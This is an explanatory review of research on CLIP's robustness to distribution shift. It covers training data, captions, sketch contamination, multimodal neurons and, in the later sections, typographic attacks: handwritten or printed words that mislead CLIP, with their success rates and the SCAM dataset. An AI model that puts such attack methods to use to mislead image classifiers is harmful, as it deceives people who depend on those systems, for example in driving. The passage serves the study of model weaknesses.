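Both models keep about 53% of their ImageNet accuracy under distribution shift. The second model's labels still come from text, but it has no text encoder and is not trained on whole sentences.

Comparing the two experiments gives an idea of how much the images matter. The ImageNet-Captions model with OpenAI's text encoder scored 35.6% on ImageNet, almost the same as the SimCLR model. But it averaged only about 14% on the shifted sets, even leaving out ImageNet-A, its worst. The SimCLR model, which used different images and hardly any language, averaged almost 5 points higher. The two models also differ in network design, but that probably doesn't explain the gap, because OpenAI found that design did not affect robustness.

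The YFCC result also helps explain why CLIP lost its effective robustness when OpenAI fitted a classifier to ImageNet labels. The YFCC classifier learned from labels too, and it was about as robust as CLIP. The loss in OpenAI's experiment therefore probably came from fitting the classifier to ImageNet's photographs, not from using labels.

However, the size of the effect depends on using ImageNet as the reference point. *Interpreting CLIP* (Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2023) notes that Shi and colleagues found no model significantly more robust than the others when they added YFCC-15M as a second reference.

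### Prompts and the contrastive loss

The wording of the class descriptions affects CLIP's accuracy, so it could also affect its robustness. Fang and colleagues ran over a hundred experiments on a trained CLIP model, describing the classes with OpenAI's sentence templates, class names alone, or class names surrounded by random words. They also varied the number of templates and synonyms.

Some variants raised effective robustness, but only because they made the model much less accurate. Mixing a model's answers with random guesses has the same effect, since random guessing is equally inaccurate on both tests. Because these experiments changed only the wording, they don't show what happens when text embeddings are replaced altogether, as in OpenAI's fitted classifier.

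To test whether the contrastive loss made CLIP robust, Fang and colleagues looked at models pre-trained on ImageNet with SimCLRv2, SimSiam and SwAV, methods that learn by comparing images with one another. These models had little or no effective robustness. A masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden parts of a picture and uses no contrastive loss, did better but was still much less robust than CLIP. They did not determine why.

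Fang et al. (2022) concluded that the training images are the main cause of CLIP's robustness and that language helps indirectly, by making it easier to train on a much wider range of pictures. Researchers don't have to label captioned pictures by hand. Captions also need not follow a common scheme, and they can describe pictures that fit none of ImageNet's classes.

### More sources are not always better

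If varied images make a model robust, combining as many sources as possible might seem the best strategy. Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, tested this with six collections of image-text pairs. They trained CLIP models on each collection and found that the best source depended on the test:

- **ImageNetV2:** All six sources gave the same line.
- **ImageNet-Sketch:** Shutterstock, a stock-photo site, was best.
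- **ObjectNet:** RedCaps, a collection from the discussion site Reddit, was best.
- **ImageNet-R:** Shutterstock and two broad web collections, LAION and Conceptual Captions, were well ahead of the rest.

Wikipedia, the most carefully edited source, did not come out on top.

Models trained on a mix of YFCC and LAION, with 7.5 million pairs from each, were more robust than those trained on the worse source alone and less robust than those trained on the better one. As the proportions changed, robustness moved smoothly between these two levels. Using all 30 million pairs did not help, so adding the worse source diluted the better one's advantage even when all of the better source's data was included.

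Nguyen and colleagues also offer a simplified mathematical model of why the images matter so much more than their number. There are two classes, and each picture is a vector made up of a signal and random noise. The signal lies along some direction for one class and in the opposite direction for the other. Let θ be this direction in the training data, and θ₁ and θ₂ the directions in the standard and the shifted test. Let ρ₁ and ρ₂ measure how strong the signal is compared with the noise in each test. Then, apart from a small error,

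Φ⁻¹(acc₂) = [ρ₂ · cos(θ₂, θ) / (ρ₁ · cos(θ₁, θ))] · Φ⁻¹(acc₁)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function, and it stretches the accuracy scale much as the logit does. The fraction in square brackets is the slope of the line. A larger training set or a better algorithm raises both accuracies but doesn't change the slope, because these factors cancel. The training data affects the slope only through the angles, which reflect how closely the training pictures resemble those in each test. Mixing two datasets gives an intermediate direction and therefore an intermediate slope.

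This model describes a linear classifier with two classes, so it can't prove anything about CLIP. But it fits the pattern in the experiments, and it gives "diversity" a narrower meaning. Added images help if they are closer to the shifted test data than the existing images are, and they can hurt if they are further away.

### Evidence that captions help

In *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) argue that the contrastive loss and detailed captions, not just the images, make a model more robust. They describe two ways this could happen.

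In the first case, nearly all the cows in the training pictures stand on grass. Grass looks much the same everywhere, while cows vary in shape and colour. A label-trained model only has to output "cow", so it can rely on the grass. A contrastive model also has to match each cow picture with its own caption rather than another cow's. If the captions describe the individual animals, the model has to learn what cows look like.

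The mathematical version gives each picture two numbers, c for the cow and g for the grass. Let v be the variance of c within a class, and p the share of training pictures in which the background matches the class. For a contrastive model, the similarity between a picture and the prompt for "cow" is then roughly

(1 + v) · c + (2p − 1) · g

With v = 1 and p close to 1, the cow counts about twice as much as the grass. Xue and colleagues prove that the contrastive model then gets at least 81% right on a test with random backgrounds, where no model could exceed 85%. A label-trained model gets at most 67%. On pictures with a misleading background, the contrastive model gets 69% and the label-trained one at most 33%. But if the captions mention only "cow" and don't describe the animal, the contrastive model's accuracy on these pictures falls to about 50%, which is no better than guessing.

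In the second mechanism, captions for one class teach the model about another. Suppose the pictures labelled "tree" all show green leaves, but some wolf pictures have bare trees in the background. Training on labels does not reward a model for learning about the trees in the wolf pictures. If the captions mention them, a contrastive model can learn that trees need not be green. This benefit also disappears when the captions contain only the class name.

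The experiments with real photographs are weaker support than the theory. Xue and colleagues compared captions with labels by training a small network on top of OpenAI's pretrained CLIP encoders, which they kept fixed. Caption training gave higher effective robustness, but both models relied on an image encoder that had already learned from 400 million image-text pairs. The comparison therefore can't show how captions affect the training of the encoder itself.

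One experiment did train whole models from scratch. When the contrastive loss excluded all comparisons between pictures and captions of the same class, robustness fell, as expected from the cow example. However, the experiment compared two forms of caption training and included no label-trained model.

These results conflict less with those of Fang and colleagues than they first appear to. The theory predicts a benefit only when captions describe how pictures of the same class differ, and Flickr users often write about something else. For example, the text for one payphone in ImageNet-Captions includes "I might have a thing with telephones". YFCC-15M also comes from Flickr, so both main experiments used text of this kind. They show that ordinary Flickr text adds little robustness, but not whether precise descriptions would add more.

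Researchers disagree about whether training on labels reduces robustness. Xue and colleagues argue that robustness depends on zero-shot classification, and that training a classifier on labels brings back the weaknesses of supervised learning. But the YFCC classifier was trained on labels and was about as robust as CLIP, which is evidence against this as a general rule.

Two more recent studies also point to a limited role for language. In one, *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) added clip art, paintings, sketches and other styles to a training set of mostly ordinary photographs. Both CLIP and supervised classifiers became more robust as the number of styles grew, but CLIP was consistently ahead. They suggest that richer captions may explain its lead. If so, the benefit came from the photographs' captions, because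 the pictures in other styles had only standard captions such as "an image of a dog".

*Data or Language Supervision* (2025) compared CLIP with DINO, which learns from images alone, after training both on the same pictures in closely matched ways. The two were about equally robust. CLIP was better at telling similar categories apart, by about 9 points in one comparison, so captions seem to help an encoder learn these distinctions.

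Crabbé and colleagues found a similar division inside the networks. Even CLIP models that lacked effective robustness after training on ImageNet-Captions encoded many distinct visual concepts, which the researchers attribute to language. Learning more concepts from captions evidently isn't enough to make a model robust. Most of the robust models also had a few output components far larger than the rest, and none of the non-robust models did.

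### From small models to CLIP

The main caption-trained model in the ImageNet-Captions experiment scored 31.5% on ImageNet, less than half the score of OpenAI's best CLIP model. Applying the results to CLIP therefore assumes that the trend lines continue far beyond the accuracies tested. Nguyen and colleagues defend this assumption for their own small models by citing the OpenCLIP developers' finding that models trained on 15 million pairs or fewer follow the same trend as OpenAI's.

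Feuer, Joshi and colleagues were less willing to extrapolate in *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023). They limited the task to 100 ImageNet classes so that models could become accurate even with modest training sets, and collected pictures with both labels and captions. A ResNet-50 trained on 2.4 million labelled pictures was about as accurate and robust as OpenAI's ResNet-50 CLIP. With the same training data, the accurate label-trained models were more robust than the caption-trained ones.

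This supports the view that captions aren't necessary for robustness, but it doesn't show that 2.4 million images can replace 400 million in general. The smaller set was chosen for the 100 classes in the test and has about 24,000 images per class, compared with about 1,300 in ImageNet. OpenAI's model also had to learn about many other subjects from the web. Feuer and colleagues also cite a contrary result from Santurkar and colleagues (2022), who found that caption training gave more robust models than SimCLR when the dataset was large and the captions were descriptive and consistent.

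A direct test would be to train a supervised model on the same images as CLIP, but OpenAI has not released them. Outside researchers also can't check how descriptive the captions were, so they can't tell how much the mechanisms Xue and colleagues proposed contributed to the original model's robustness.

It is also unclear which property of the images matters most. Web collections differ from ImageNet in subjects, backgrounds, viewpoints and styles all at once, and most of these studies replaced one whole collection with another. Only Kempf and colleagues varied the mix of styles while holding the other factors as constant as they could.

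## Has CLIP learned to generalise to sketches, or did it see them in training?

CLIP recognises sketches, paintings and other renditions mainly because it saw many of them in training. When researchers trained CLIP models on photographs alone, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, while accuracy on photographs hardly changed. But these models still recognised some renditions, so the ability doesn't depend entirely on having seen such images in training.

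Fang and colleagues traced CLIP's robustness to its training images but did not identify which property of the images mattered. One possibility was that CLIP had already seen similar drawings and paintings in training, since web collections contain many of them.

Training data can overlap with a test set in two ways. Sample contamination means that the training data contain copies or near copies of particular test images. Domain contamination means that they contain the same kind of image as the test set, even if no test image has a duplicate. For a test of sketches, any sketch in the training data counts as domain contamination, whatever object it shows.

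### Removing the closest matches

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues tested whether close matches between training and test images explained CLIP's scores. OpenAI's training images are not public, so the team used LAION-400M. They first removed duplicates and near duplicates, which left about 200 million images that they call LAION-200M.

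Similarity here means the cosine similarity of two images' embeddings in an existing CLIP model, which reflects both content and style. About 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch images had near duplicates in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP was also more accurate on test images that closely matched a training image. It classified 35% of sketches correctly when the nearest training image had a similarity of 0.38, and up to 69% when the training data contained a duplicate.

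This correlation doesn't prove that the matches caused the higher accuracy, since common objects may be both easier to recognise and more frequent on the web. The researchers therefore removed the matches and retrained CLIP. Their pruning rule uses ImageNet as the yardstick:

1. For each test image t, find the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and call its similarity s(t).
2. Remove every LAION image whose similarity to t is greater than s(t).

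Suppose a test sketch of a dog has a similarity of 0.6 to its nearest ImageNet picture. The rule then removes every LAION image whose similarity to that sketch is above 0.6. After the researchers applied this rule to every test image, no remaining LAION image was closer to a test image than its nearest ImageNet picture was. They also added ImageNet's training images to LAION, with captions such as "a photo of a dog", so that the nearest match would be equally close in both collections.

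The table shows the accuracy in percent of the CLIP models they trained on the full and the pruned data.

| Training data | Images removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LAION-200M plus ImageNet | none | 68.7 | 50.2 | 72.9 |
| Pruned against ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3 | 44.8 | 69.4 |
| Pruned against ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7 | 46.9 | 69.5 |
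| Pruned against six test sets at once | 12.4 million | 68.1 | 44.1 | 67.9 |

Pruning the training data against ImageNet-Sketch lowered CLIP's accuracy on that benchmark by 5.4 points, and pruning against ImageNet-R lowered its accuracy on ImageNet-R by 3.4 points. These losses are small compared with CLIP's advantage over models trained on ImageNet. An ImageNet-trained model with 68.3% accuracy on ImageNet would be expected to reach roughly 14% on ImageNet-Sketch, whereas CLIP trained on the pruned data reached 44.8%.

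Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that close matches explained some of CLIP's performance, but not most of it. Sketches of other things remained in the training data, so they did not claim to have tested CLIP on an entirely unfamiliar kind of image. Removing all sketches would require a classifier that recognises them, and the researchers doubted that the boundary between sketches and other images was clear enough. They wondered, for example, how to treat tattoos or small drawings on objects in photographs.

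### Sorting photographs from renditions

A year later, a team with many of the same members built such classifiers and applied them to the data from the 2023 experiment (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*). By their count, at least 6.4% of the images left after pruning against all six tests were still renditions, about 11 million in total. Pruning against ImageNet-R had removed only 2.4 million of the 15.7 million clear renditions in LAION-200M.

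The pruning rule left so many because it compares individual pictures. A test sketch of a dog may well be closer to a photograph of a dog than to a sketch of a teapot. The teapot sketch then stays in the training data, so CLIP can still learn from it how sketches depict things.

To remove renditions as a whole category, the researchers first labelled 19,000 random LAION images by hand, along with 1,000 from each of twelve test sets. Six of the test sets came from ImageNet or its relatives, and six from DomainNet, which shows 345 classes in several styles. They counted a picture as natural if it had fine, realistic texture, and as a rendition if its texture was flat or simplified. They labelled a picture as ambiguous if it mixed the two or fitted neither, as with images consisting mainly of text.

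One researcher originally labelled the images, at a rate of 750 to 1,000 an hour. Two colleagues later relabelled 3,000 of them, and the majority label matched the original for 93% of those.

The team then trained several classifiers on 13,000 of the labelled LAION images and chose one to find natural images and another to find renditions. They set both to a precision of 98% on the validation images, meaning that 98% of the images a classifier selected had the right label. Because this setting is strict, the classifiers found only 41% of the natural images and 35% of the renditions in the same set.

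Applied to LAION-200M, the classifiers produced two datasets:

- **LAION-Natural:** about 57 million images, almost all photographs.
- **LAION-Rendition:** about 16 million drawings, paintings, graphics and similar pictures.

The 16 million renditions are 7.9% of LAION-200M. This is a lower bound, and a less strict setting gives 13.9%. The strict setting gives 0.4% for ImageNet's training set, or about 5,000 images.

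The test sets needed cleaning too. Of 1,000 ImageNet-R pictures the team labelled by hand, 859 were renditions, 119 were ambiguous and 22 were natural. The cleaned ImageNet-R keeps the 15,847 of 30,000 pictures that the strict classifier classified as renditions. The cleaned ImageNet-Sketch keeps 34,564 of 50,889.

### Training with and without renditions

The researchers used these datasets to train small CLIP models from scratch. The image encoder was ViT-B/32, a "Base" vision transformer with 32-pixel patches. The main comparison involves four training sets, each with 57 million images:

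- LAION-Natural alone
- LAION-Natural with 13 million of its images replaced by renditions
- LAION-Natural with 16 million of its images replaced by renditions
- A random sample of LAION-200M

The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned test sets. The natural average covers five test sets and the rendition average covers seven, including ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and the non-photographic parts of DomainNet.

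| Training data | Natural images (%) | Renditions (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LAION-Natural | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| With 13 million renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| With 16 million renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |
| Random sample | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Trained without renditions, CLIP classified 17.8% of the test renditions correctly, less than half the 39.6% it reached when trained on the random sample. Replacing 16 million photographs with renditions raised the score to 42.1% and lowered the score on natural images by only about one point. A general decline in the model's quality therefore can't explain the photograph-only model's low score.

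This model scored 22.0% on the original rendition tests, over 4 points more than on the cleaned ones, while the other models' scores changed by about a point at most. The original tests still contained some photographs, which evidently made this model, trained on photographs, look better at recognising renditions than it was.

Effective robustness showed the same pattern. On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, models trained on LAION-Natural were about as robust as models trained on ordinary LAION data. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, the LAION-Natural models were much closer to supervised ImageNet models. So renditions in the training data explain much of CLIP's advantage on renditions, but not its advantage on unusual photographs. Web photographs may help there because they include more unusual angles and settings, but this experiment did not test that.

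Mayilvahanan and colleagues also checked whether the few renditions in ImageNet help supervised models. They trained ResNet-50 classifiers on ImageNet subsets filtered to contain only natural images, and on unfiltered subsets of similar size. The two groups had similar accuracy, so the renditions apparently help little.

The 2023 and 2024 results are compatible because the experiments removed different images from the training data. Removing the pictures closest to the test images has a limited effect on performance if millions of other renditions remain, but removing nearly all clear renditions has a much larger one. The finding that CLIP can perform well without close matches still stands, but the 2024 study undermines the idea that CLIP had generalised to an unfamiliar kind of image.

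### How many renditions does CLIP need?

Two further experiments varied the mix of photographs and renditions. In one, the researchers changed the proportions while keeping the total number of images fixed. The range of mixes that gave the best combined accuracy on natural images and renditions was similar for datasets of different sizes.

The paper is inconsistent about that range, however. In the text, the recommended range is from one rendition for every three photographs to equal numbers of each, but in the caption of the results figure, it is from equal numbers to three renditions per photograph. Both ranges include equal numbers. The results for 57 million images don't show which range is right, though they suggest that CLIP benefits from a larger share of renditions than the web provides. Going from 13 to 16 million renditions, or from 23% to 28% of the data, still raised the score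 on renditions by 1.3 points and lowered it on natural images by only 0.4.

In the other experiment, the researchers added more and more renditions to a fixed set of photographs. The more photographs a model had, the fewer renditions it needed to reach a given accuracy on renditions. Training on photographs therefore helps CLIP recognise drawings, but a small number of renditions improved the score more than a far larger number of additional photographs did. Renditions also helped slightly on natural images, but the benefit soon levelled off.

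### Does the result apply to OpenAI's CLIP?

The largest of these training sets has 57 million images, about a seventh of the number OpenAI used, and ViT-B/32 is much smaller than OpenAI's best model. To see whether dataset size mattered, Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained models on 4, 16, 30, 45 and 57 million natural images and compared each with a model trained on an equally large random sample of LAION-200M. On most of the cleaned rendition tests, the model trained on natural images was about 0.4 times as accurate as the one trained on the LAION sample, and this ratio was stable across dataset sizes.

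The researchers expect the result to hold for larger datasets. As a rough illustration, multiplying the best OpenAI model's 88.9% on ImageNet-R by 0.4 gives about 36%, close to the supervised ResNet-101's 37.7%. The same calculation for ImageNet-Sketch gives 24%, compared with ResNet-101's 25.2%. But a ratio measured on models with about 40% accuracy may not hold for one with nearly 90%, and nobody outside OpenAI can check how many renditions the model's training data contained.

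The definition of a rendition also limits the result. A realistic computer-generated picture counts as natural if it has fine texture, so these pictures could remain in LAION-Natural. A photograph of a sculpture can keep the fine texture of stone or wood, and the labelling rules treat a sculpture surrounded by real objects as ambiguous. ImageNet-R includes sculptures, but its cleaned version probably has fewer. The result is therefore most reliable for drawings, paintings and graphics with simplified surfaces.

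The strict classifiers may also have changed which objects the training images show, because the team did not control for this. If LAION-Rendition shows some of the tested objects more often than LAION-Natural does, part of the improvement from adding renditions would come from the extra examples of those objects. A large effect seems unlikely, because adding renditions did not improve the average on natural images, most of which show the same classes.

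The remaining accuracy of 17.8% is still far above chance, which is at most 0.5% on tests with 200 or more classes. Some of it could come from renditions that the classifier missed, because an error rate of 2% would leave over a million wrongly sorted images in LAION-Natural. But ImageNet models also recognise some sketches after training almost entirely on photographs, so it is reasonable to think that CLIP generalises to some extent.

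The abstract of *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* goes further than this evidence when it says that training on web-scale data creates only "the illusion" of generalisation to new kinds of images. The results better fit the more cautious claim on the paper's project page that renditions in the training set significantly influence CLIP's performance.

### New combinations of object and style

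The 2023 study left open whether CLIP can recognise a sketch of a dog if it has seen photographs of dogs and sketches of cats, but no sketches of dogs. Researchers call this ability compositional generalisation, because the model has to combine an object and a style that it has only seen separately. Domain generalisation is the ability to recognise objects in a style that was absent from training.

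Kempf and colleagues tested both in their 2025 experiments with controlled mixtures of styles. They divided the DomainNet classes into two groups and always tested on the same group. For the sketch test, every model was trained on photographs of the tested classes, but only the model in the last row of the table was also trained on sketches of them.

| Training data | Accuracy on the tested sketches (%) |
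| --- | --- |
| Mostly photographs | 19.5 |
| Photographs, and sketches of other classes | 19.2 |
| Photographs and four other styles, no sketches | 30.1 |
| Photographs, four other styles, and sketches of other classes | 28.1 |
| The same, plus sketches of the tested classes | 44.3 |

Adding clip art, paintings, infographics and simple doodles to the training data raised accuracy on sketches by more than 10 points, even though the model had seen no sketches from DomainNet. Some styles helped much more than others, and a few slightly lowered accuracy on the tested style. Variety therefore helped mainly when the added styles had something in common with the tested style. A model that had seen sketches of the tested classes was still 14 points more accurate.

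Surprisingly, sketches of other classes did not help. When the training data included four other styles, adding these sketches lowered accuracy by 2 points. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned a shortcut. If all the sketches in training show cats, horses and a few other animals, the model can learn that a sketch must show one of those animals, and then misclassify a sketch of a dog as one of them.

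To test this, they replaced the training sketches with sketches of classes that were not among the possible answers. The shortcut could no longer lead to a wrong answer, and accuracy rose from 28.1% to 36.9%. The photograph-based model scored 19.5% and the model that had seen sketches of the tested classes scored 44.3%, so the new sketches closed about 70% of the gap between them. CLIP can therefore recognise new combinations of object and style, but how well it does so depends heavily on which combinations it has already seen.

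This may explain the 2023 result. After the pruning, LAION still contained millions of renditions, as well as photographs of all the tested classes, and CLIP may have combined what it learned from the two. Kempf and colleagues suggest that this could be the main reason for the small loss in accuracy, but add that other factors need to be ruled out. The pruning left some sketches of every class, so some of the sketches CLIP recognised may not have been new combinations.

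The ability broke down almost completely on the doodles in the Quickdraw part of DomainNet, which consist of a few crude lines. A model trained on varied styles classified 50.7% of the doodles correctly when it had seen doodles of the same classes, but only 1.7% when it hadn't. It had learned to recognise doodles of the classes it had seen without learning how doodles in general relate to other pictures.

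The researchers first blamed the captions, because half of them named the style as well as the object, which could encourage the model to keep doodles apart from other pictures. When they used only captions that left out the style, the final embeddings of doodles moved closer to those of other pictures of the same class, but accuracy on the unseen classes fell to 0.7%.

They then looked at the earlier layers of that model. For each class and style, they identified the neurons (single units of the network) that most affected the model's output and traced which earlier neurons influenced them. Doodles shared fewer of these neurons with other styles than the other styles shared with one another. The model therefore seems to have processed doodles partly by a separate route, which prevented it from applying what it had learned about an object from photographs or paintings. But this is a correlation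 in a single failing style, and the researchers did not show that making the model share more neurons between styles would fix the problem.

The experiments used up to about 10 million training images, far fewer than OpenAI's 400 million. The main findings held for three base datasets, for other image encoders, and for SigLIP's loss function. Kempf and colleagues lacked the computing power to repeat the experiments on a collection the size of LAION, so they could not test whether much more data would eliminate the remaining gap if it contained no close matches to the test images.

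## What happens when a misleading word is written on or beside an object?

CLIP often names the word instead of the object. In OpenAI's tests, the most effective words changed CLIP's answer on 97% of pictures. In a later test of 99 CLIP-type encoders, a handwritten note beside the object lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average. The OpenAI model that correctly classifies 88.9% of ImageNet-R's renditions lost 65 points.

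### Neurons that respond to a thing and to its name

A written word can mislead CLIP because its image encoder recognises concepts in writing as well as in photographs and drawings. OpenAI researchers discovered this by examining individual neurons in CLIP, which they compared with neurons in the human brain. Neuroscientists had reported in 2005 that some human neurons respond to one particular person. According to OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, the post that announced the CLIP finding, the best known of these human neurons responds to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, sketches of her and her written name, but not to other names.

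Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, found similar neurons in every version of CLIP they examined. They call these neurons multimodal because each responds to a concept in several forms. Most of their work concerns a mid-sized CLIP model with a convolutional image encoder, and in particular its last convolutional layer. They studied each neuron in three ways:

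- They collected the pictures that activated it most strongly.
- They computed an artificial image that activates it as strongly as possible.
- They turned English words into images and recorded which words activated it most.

One CLIP neuron responds to photographs of spiders and of people in Spider-Man costumes, to comics and drawings of Spider-Man, and to an image of the word "spider". Another responds to the colour yellow and to the written words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". By comparison, a neuron that detects people in Inception v1, an older supervised model, responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

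Goh and colleagues checked a sample of 50 neurons from the layer and judged that 76% had a clear meaning, give or take 12 percentage points. Another 18% responded to several unrelated but recognisable things. The researchers could not interpret the remaining 6%.

The neurons also respond to related concepts, though more weakly. To study one that responds to Donald Trump, Goh and colleagues hand-labelled about 650 pictures that activated it to different degrees. More than 90% of the pictures that activated it most strongly were related to Trump. Pictures of people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence, activated it more weakly. The researchers therefore compare the neurons to topics rather than to detectors for one object.

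Another experiment tested whether the image encoder responds to what words mean or only to how they look. The researchers gave it images of single words and subtracted the average response to all words, to remove the effect of black text on a white background. They then found the words with the most similar responses. For "Xbox", these included "gaming", "Nintendo" and "PlayStation", which look nothing like it. For "France", they included "French" and "Paris", but also "Francis", which is similar only in spelling. So the encoder represents both meaning and spelling. Some neurons seem to respond to spelling alone, including one that responds to words ending in "-ing", even when the text is rotated or the font size changes.

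OpenAI sees these neurons as a simple explanation of CLIP's versatility, including its accuracy on sketches, cartoons and statues. The neurons show how the network can treat a photograph and a drawing of the same thing alike, but not how it learned to do so. Later experiments with filtered training data indicate that CLIP needs many renditions in its training data. Single neurons also give an incomplete picture of the network. For example, CLIP can often recognise San Francisco in a photograph, but OpenAI found no neuron for the city.

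### The apple and the poodle

Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, was the first to notice that it was learning to read. When the team found that CLIP used text to classify images, he suggested researching attacks that use misleading text. His colleague Chelsea Voss then tested whether these attacks worked.

The best-known example is a Granny Smith apple with a handwritten note saying "iPod". The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* reported that CLIP recognised the apple as an iPod. The researchers also tried other labels on the apple, and according to Vice's *Ultra sophisticated computer vision defeated by pen and paper*, CLIP identified the label instead of the apple every time. Goh and colleagues are a little more cautious about handwritten labels in general, reporting that putting them on several common objects often changed the classification.

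The invented example from earlier shows how such a change can come about. Without a note, the apple had a similarity of 0.27 with "apple" and 0.22 with "iPod", which gave "apple" a probability of about 99.3%. Suppose that the note lowers the similarity with "apple" to 0.25 and raises the one with "iPod" to 0.29. With the scale at 100, the probability of "iPod" is

e²⁹ / (e²⁵ + e²⁹) = 1 / (1 + e⁻⁴) ≈ 0.982

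or about 98%. The answer has gone from near certainty about the apple to near certainty about the iPod, although neither similarity changed by more than 0.07.

In this example the similarity with "apple" hardly falls, so the embedding still reflects the apple, and a probability of 98% for "iPod" doesn't mean that the model failed to detect the fruit. The picture contains both an apple and the word "iPod", but the user has offered no class such as "an apple with a note that says iPod". Arguably, this makes the task ambiguous, and the list of classes is partly at fault. That is a fair objection to saying that CLIP "thinks" it sees an iPod. But the output is still wrong, which is enough for an attacker and a problem for anyone who needs to know what the object is.

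The text in the poodle example doesn't name the wrong class. OpenAI had found a neuron that responds to both piggy banks and strings of dollar signs, and named it the finance neuron. When the researchers covered a picture of a poodle with dollar signs, CLIP classified the dog as a piggy bank. Vice reports the same result for pictures of a chainsaw, horse chestnuts and a vaulted ceiling.

Gizmodo explains that CLIP identifies a piggy bank by combining two neurons, one for finance and one for dolls and toys. Text that activates the finance neuron therefore supplies part of the evidence for a piggy bank, whatever else is in the picture. Goh and colleagues also built an ImageNet classifier that used only three neurons per class on average, and the right class was still among its top five predictions for 56.4% of the images. If a classifier can do this with so few neurons, text could plausibly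 change the answer by activating just one of them.

### How often the attacks succeeded

The researchers automated the attack to measure how often it works, which a few labelled apples could not show. They took 1,000 images from ImageNet's validation set and printed the attack text on each at the same eight positions, in the same font. An attack succeeded if it changed the model's first choice to the intended wrong class, so images the model had already assigned to that class did not count. Before the attacks, the model classified 74.2% of the images correctly.

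The researchers found some of the attack texts by looking for neurons that responded to both an object and certain words. They found others by searching through the short ImageNet class names and keeping the most effective, such as "rifle", "pizza", "radio" and "library". The table gives four of the results.

| Intended wrong class | Attack text | Pixels changed (%) | Attacks that succeeded (%) |
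| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waste container | trash | 7.6 | 95.4 |
| Great white shark | shark | 8.3 | 62.2 |
| Siamese cat | meow | 8.4 | 46.5 |
| Piggy bank | three dollar signs | 7.0 | 36.4 |

The most successful attacks had a 97% success rate while changing about 7% of the pixels. The amount of text doesn't explain the differences between attacks, because "trash" changed fewer pixels than "meow" but succeeded twice as often. Covering part of the object can't explain the successes either, because although it might cause errors, it wouldn't make the model choose a waste container for almost every picture.

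The dollar signs worked on only about a third of the images, so the poodle is not a typical case. The reason "trash" worked so much better than the other texts is less clear. Competition between similar classes may be part of it. ImageNet has several kinds of cat and shark, so "meow" could shift the prediction towards cats in general without making "Siamese cat" the first choice, which would count as a failure. But this wouldn't explain why the dollar signs were weak, since ImageNet has no other class much like a piggy bank.

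In two of the researchers' examples, the written word also changed how CLIP ranked the other classes. CLIP gave "Chihuahua" a probability of 17.5% for a picture of a chihuahua, and its next guesses were other breeds of dog. When "pizza" was printed on the picture eight times, CLIP gave "pizza" 83.7% and "Chihuahua" 1.5%. Its next guesses included pretzel, broccoli and hot dog, which suggests that the word raised the probability of food in general. When "iPod" was added to a picture of a meerkat, CLIP gave "iPod" 95.5%, and "remote control" moved ahead of "meerkat".

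The success rates in the table come from a linear probe, a classifier fitted to CLIP's image features using ImageNet labels. The probe doesn't use the text encoder, so the printed word has no class description to match and must take effect inside the image encoder. Fitting a classifier to labelled photographs therefore does not remove the weakness, although it removed most of CLIP's advantage in effective robustness.

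These rates are close to the best an attacker could expect from this method, because the researchers looked for texts that worked well and printed each one eight times. They describe their results as competitive with adversarial patches, which are stickers with a computed pattern that makes a model report a chosen object. But they note that the patch experiments used a different model.

A word that misleads CLIP in English may have no effect in another script. Goh and colleagues found a neuron that responds to "Thank You", "Merci", "Danke" and "Gracias", although OpenAI had filtered the training data to keep only English text. They found no case in which the model represented the meaning of words in Arabic, Chinese or Japanese script. Instead, it recognised the script and activated neurons for the corresponding part of the world. A Chinese word for "iPod" would probably not have made CLIP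 classify the apple as an iPod, at least in these early models.

### A comparison with human readers

People can't entirely ignore written words either. In the Stroop effect, described in 1935, people take longer and make more mistakes when naming the colour of a word's ink if the word names a different colour. Goh and colleagues had CLIP classify such words by ink colour, using zero-shot classification, and its error rate was very high. The researchers point out that people can slow down when the task is harder, whereas CLIP cannot.

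The neuron for yellow suggests why CLIP makes errors on this task. If it responds both to yellow ink and to the word "yellow", then "yellow" printed in blue activates it even though nothing in the image is yellow. Unlike people in a Stroop experiment, who know that they should name the ink colour and ignore the word, CLIP receives only a list of colours that includes both the ink colour and the colour the word names. The experiment is good evidence that CLIP doesn't separate the colour of the ink from the meaning of the word, but not that its errors have the same cause as people's.

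### Handwritten notes and 99 encoders

OpenAI tested its own models with words it had selected for their effect. *SCAM* (Subtle Character Attacks on Multimodal Models; Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) measured how vulnerable CLIP-type encoders are in general, using ordinary words not selected for their effect. A journal published the revised version, *SCAM* (2026), in March 2026, with the same design and main results.

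The dataset has 1,162 photographs of 660 objects. Each object has a single sticky note next to it with an unrelated English word or phrase, such as "taxi" beside a clock. The 206 attack words range from everyday terms to ones that matter for self-driving cars, such as "pedestrian" and "no left turn". Nine people took the photographs with different phones in homes, shops and streets, so the handwriting, lighting and viewing angles vary.

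Every scene comes in three versions:

- **SCAM:** the original photograph with the handwritten word.
- **NoSCAM:** the same photograph with the word painted over in the colour of the note.
- **SynthSCAM:** the painted-over photograph with the same word added digitally, in a standard font and the colour of the original ink.

All three versions of the picture include the note, so if a model gets NoSCAM right and SCAM wrong, the writing must have caused the error, not the paper or anything else in the scene.

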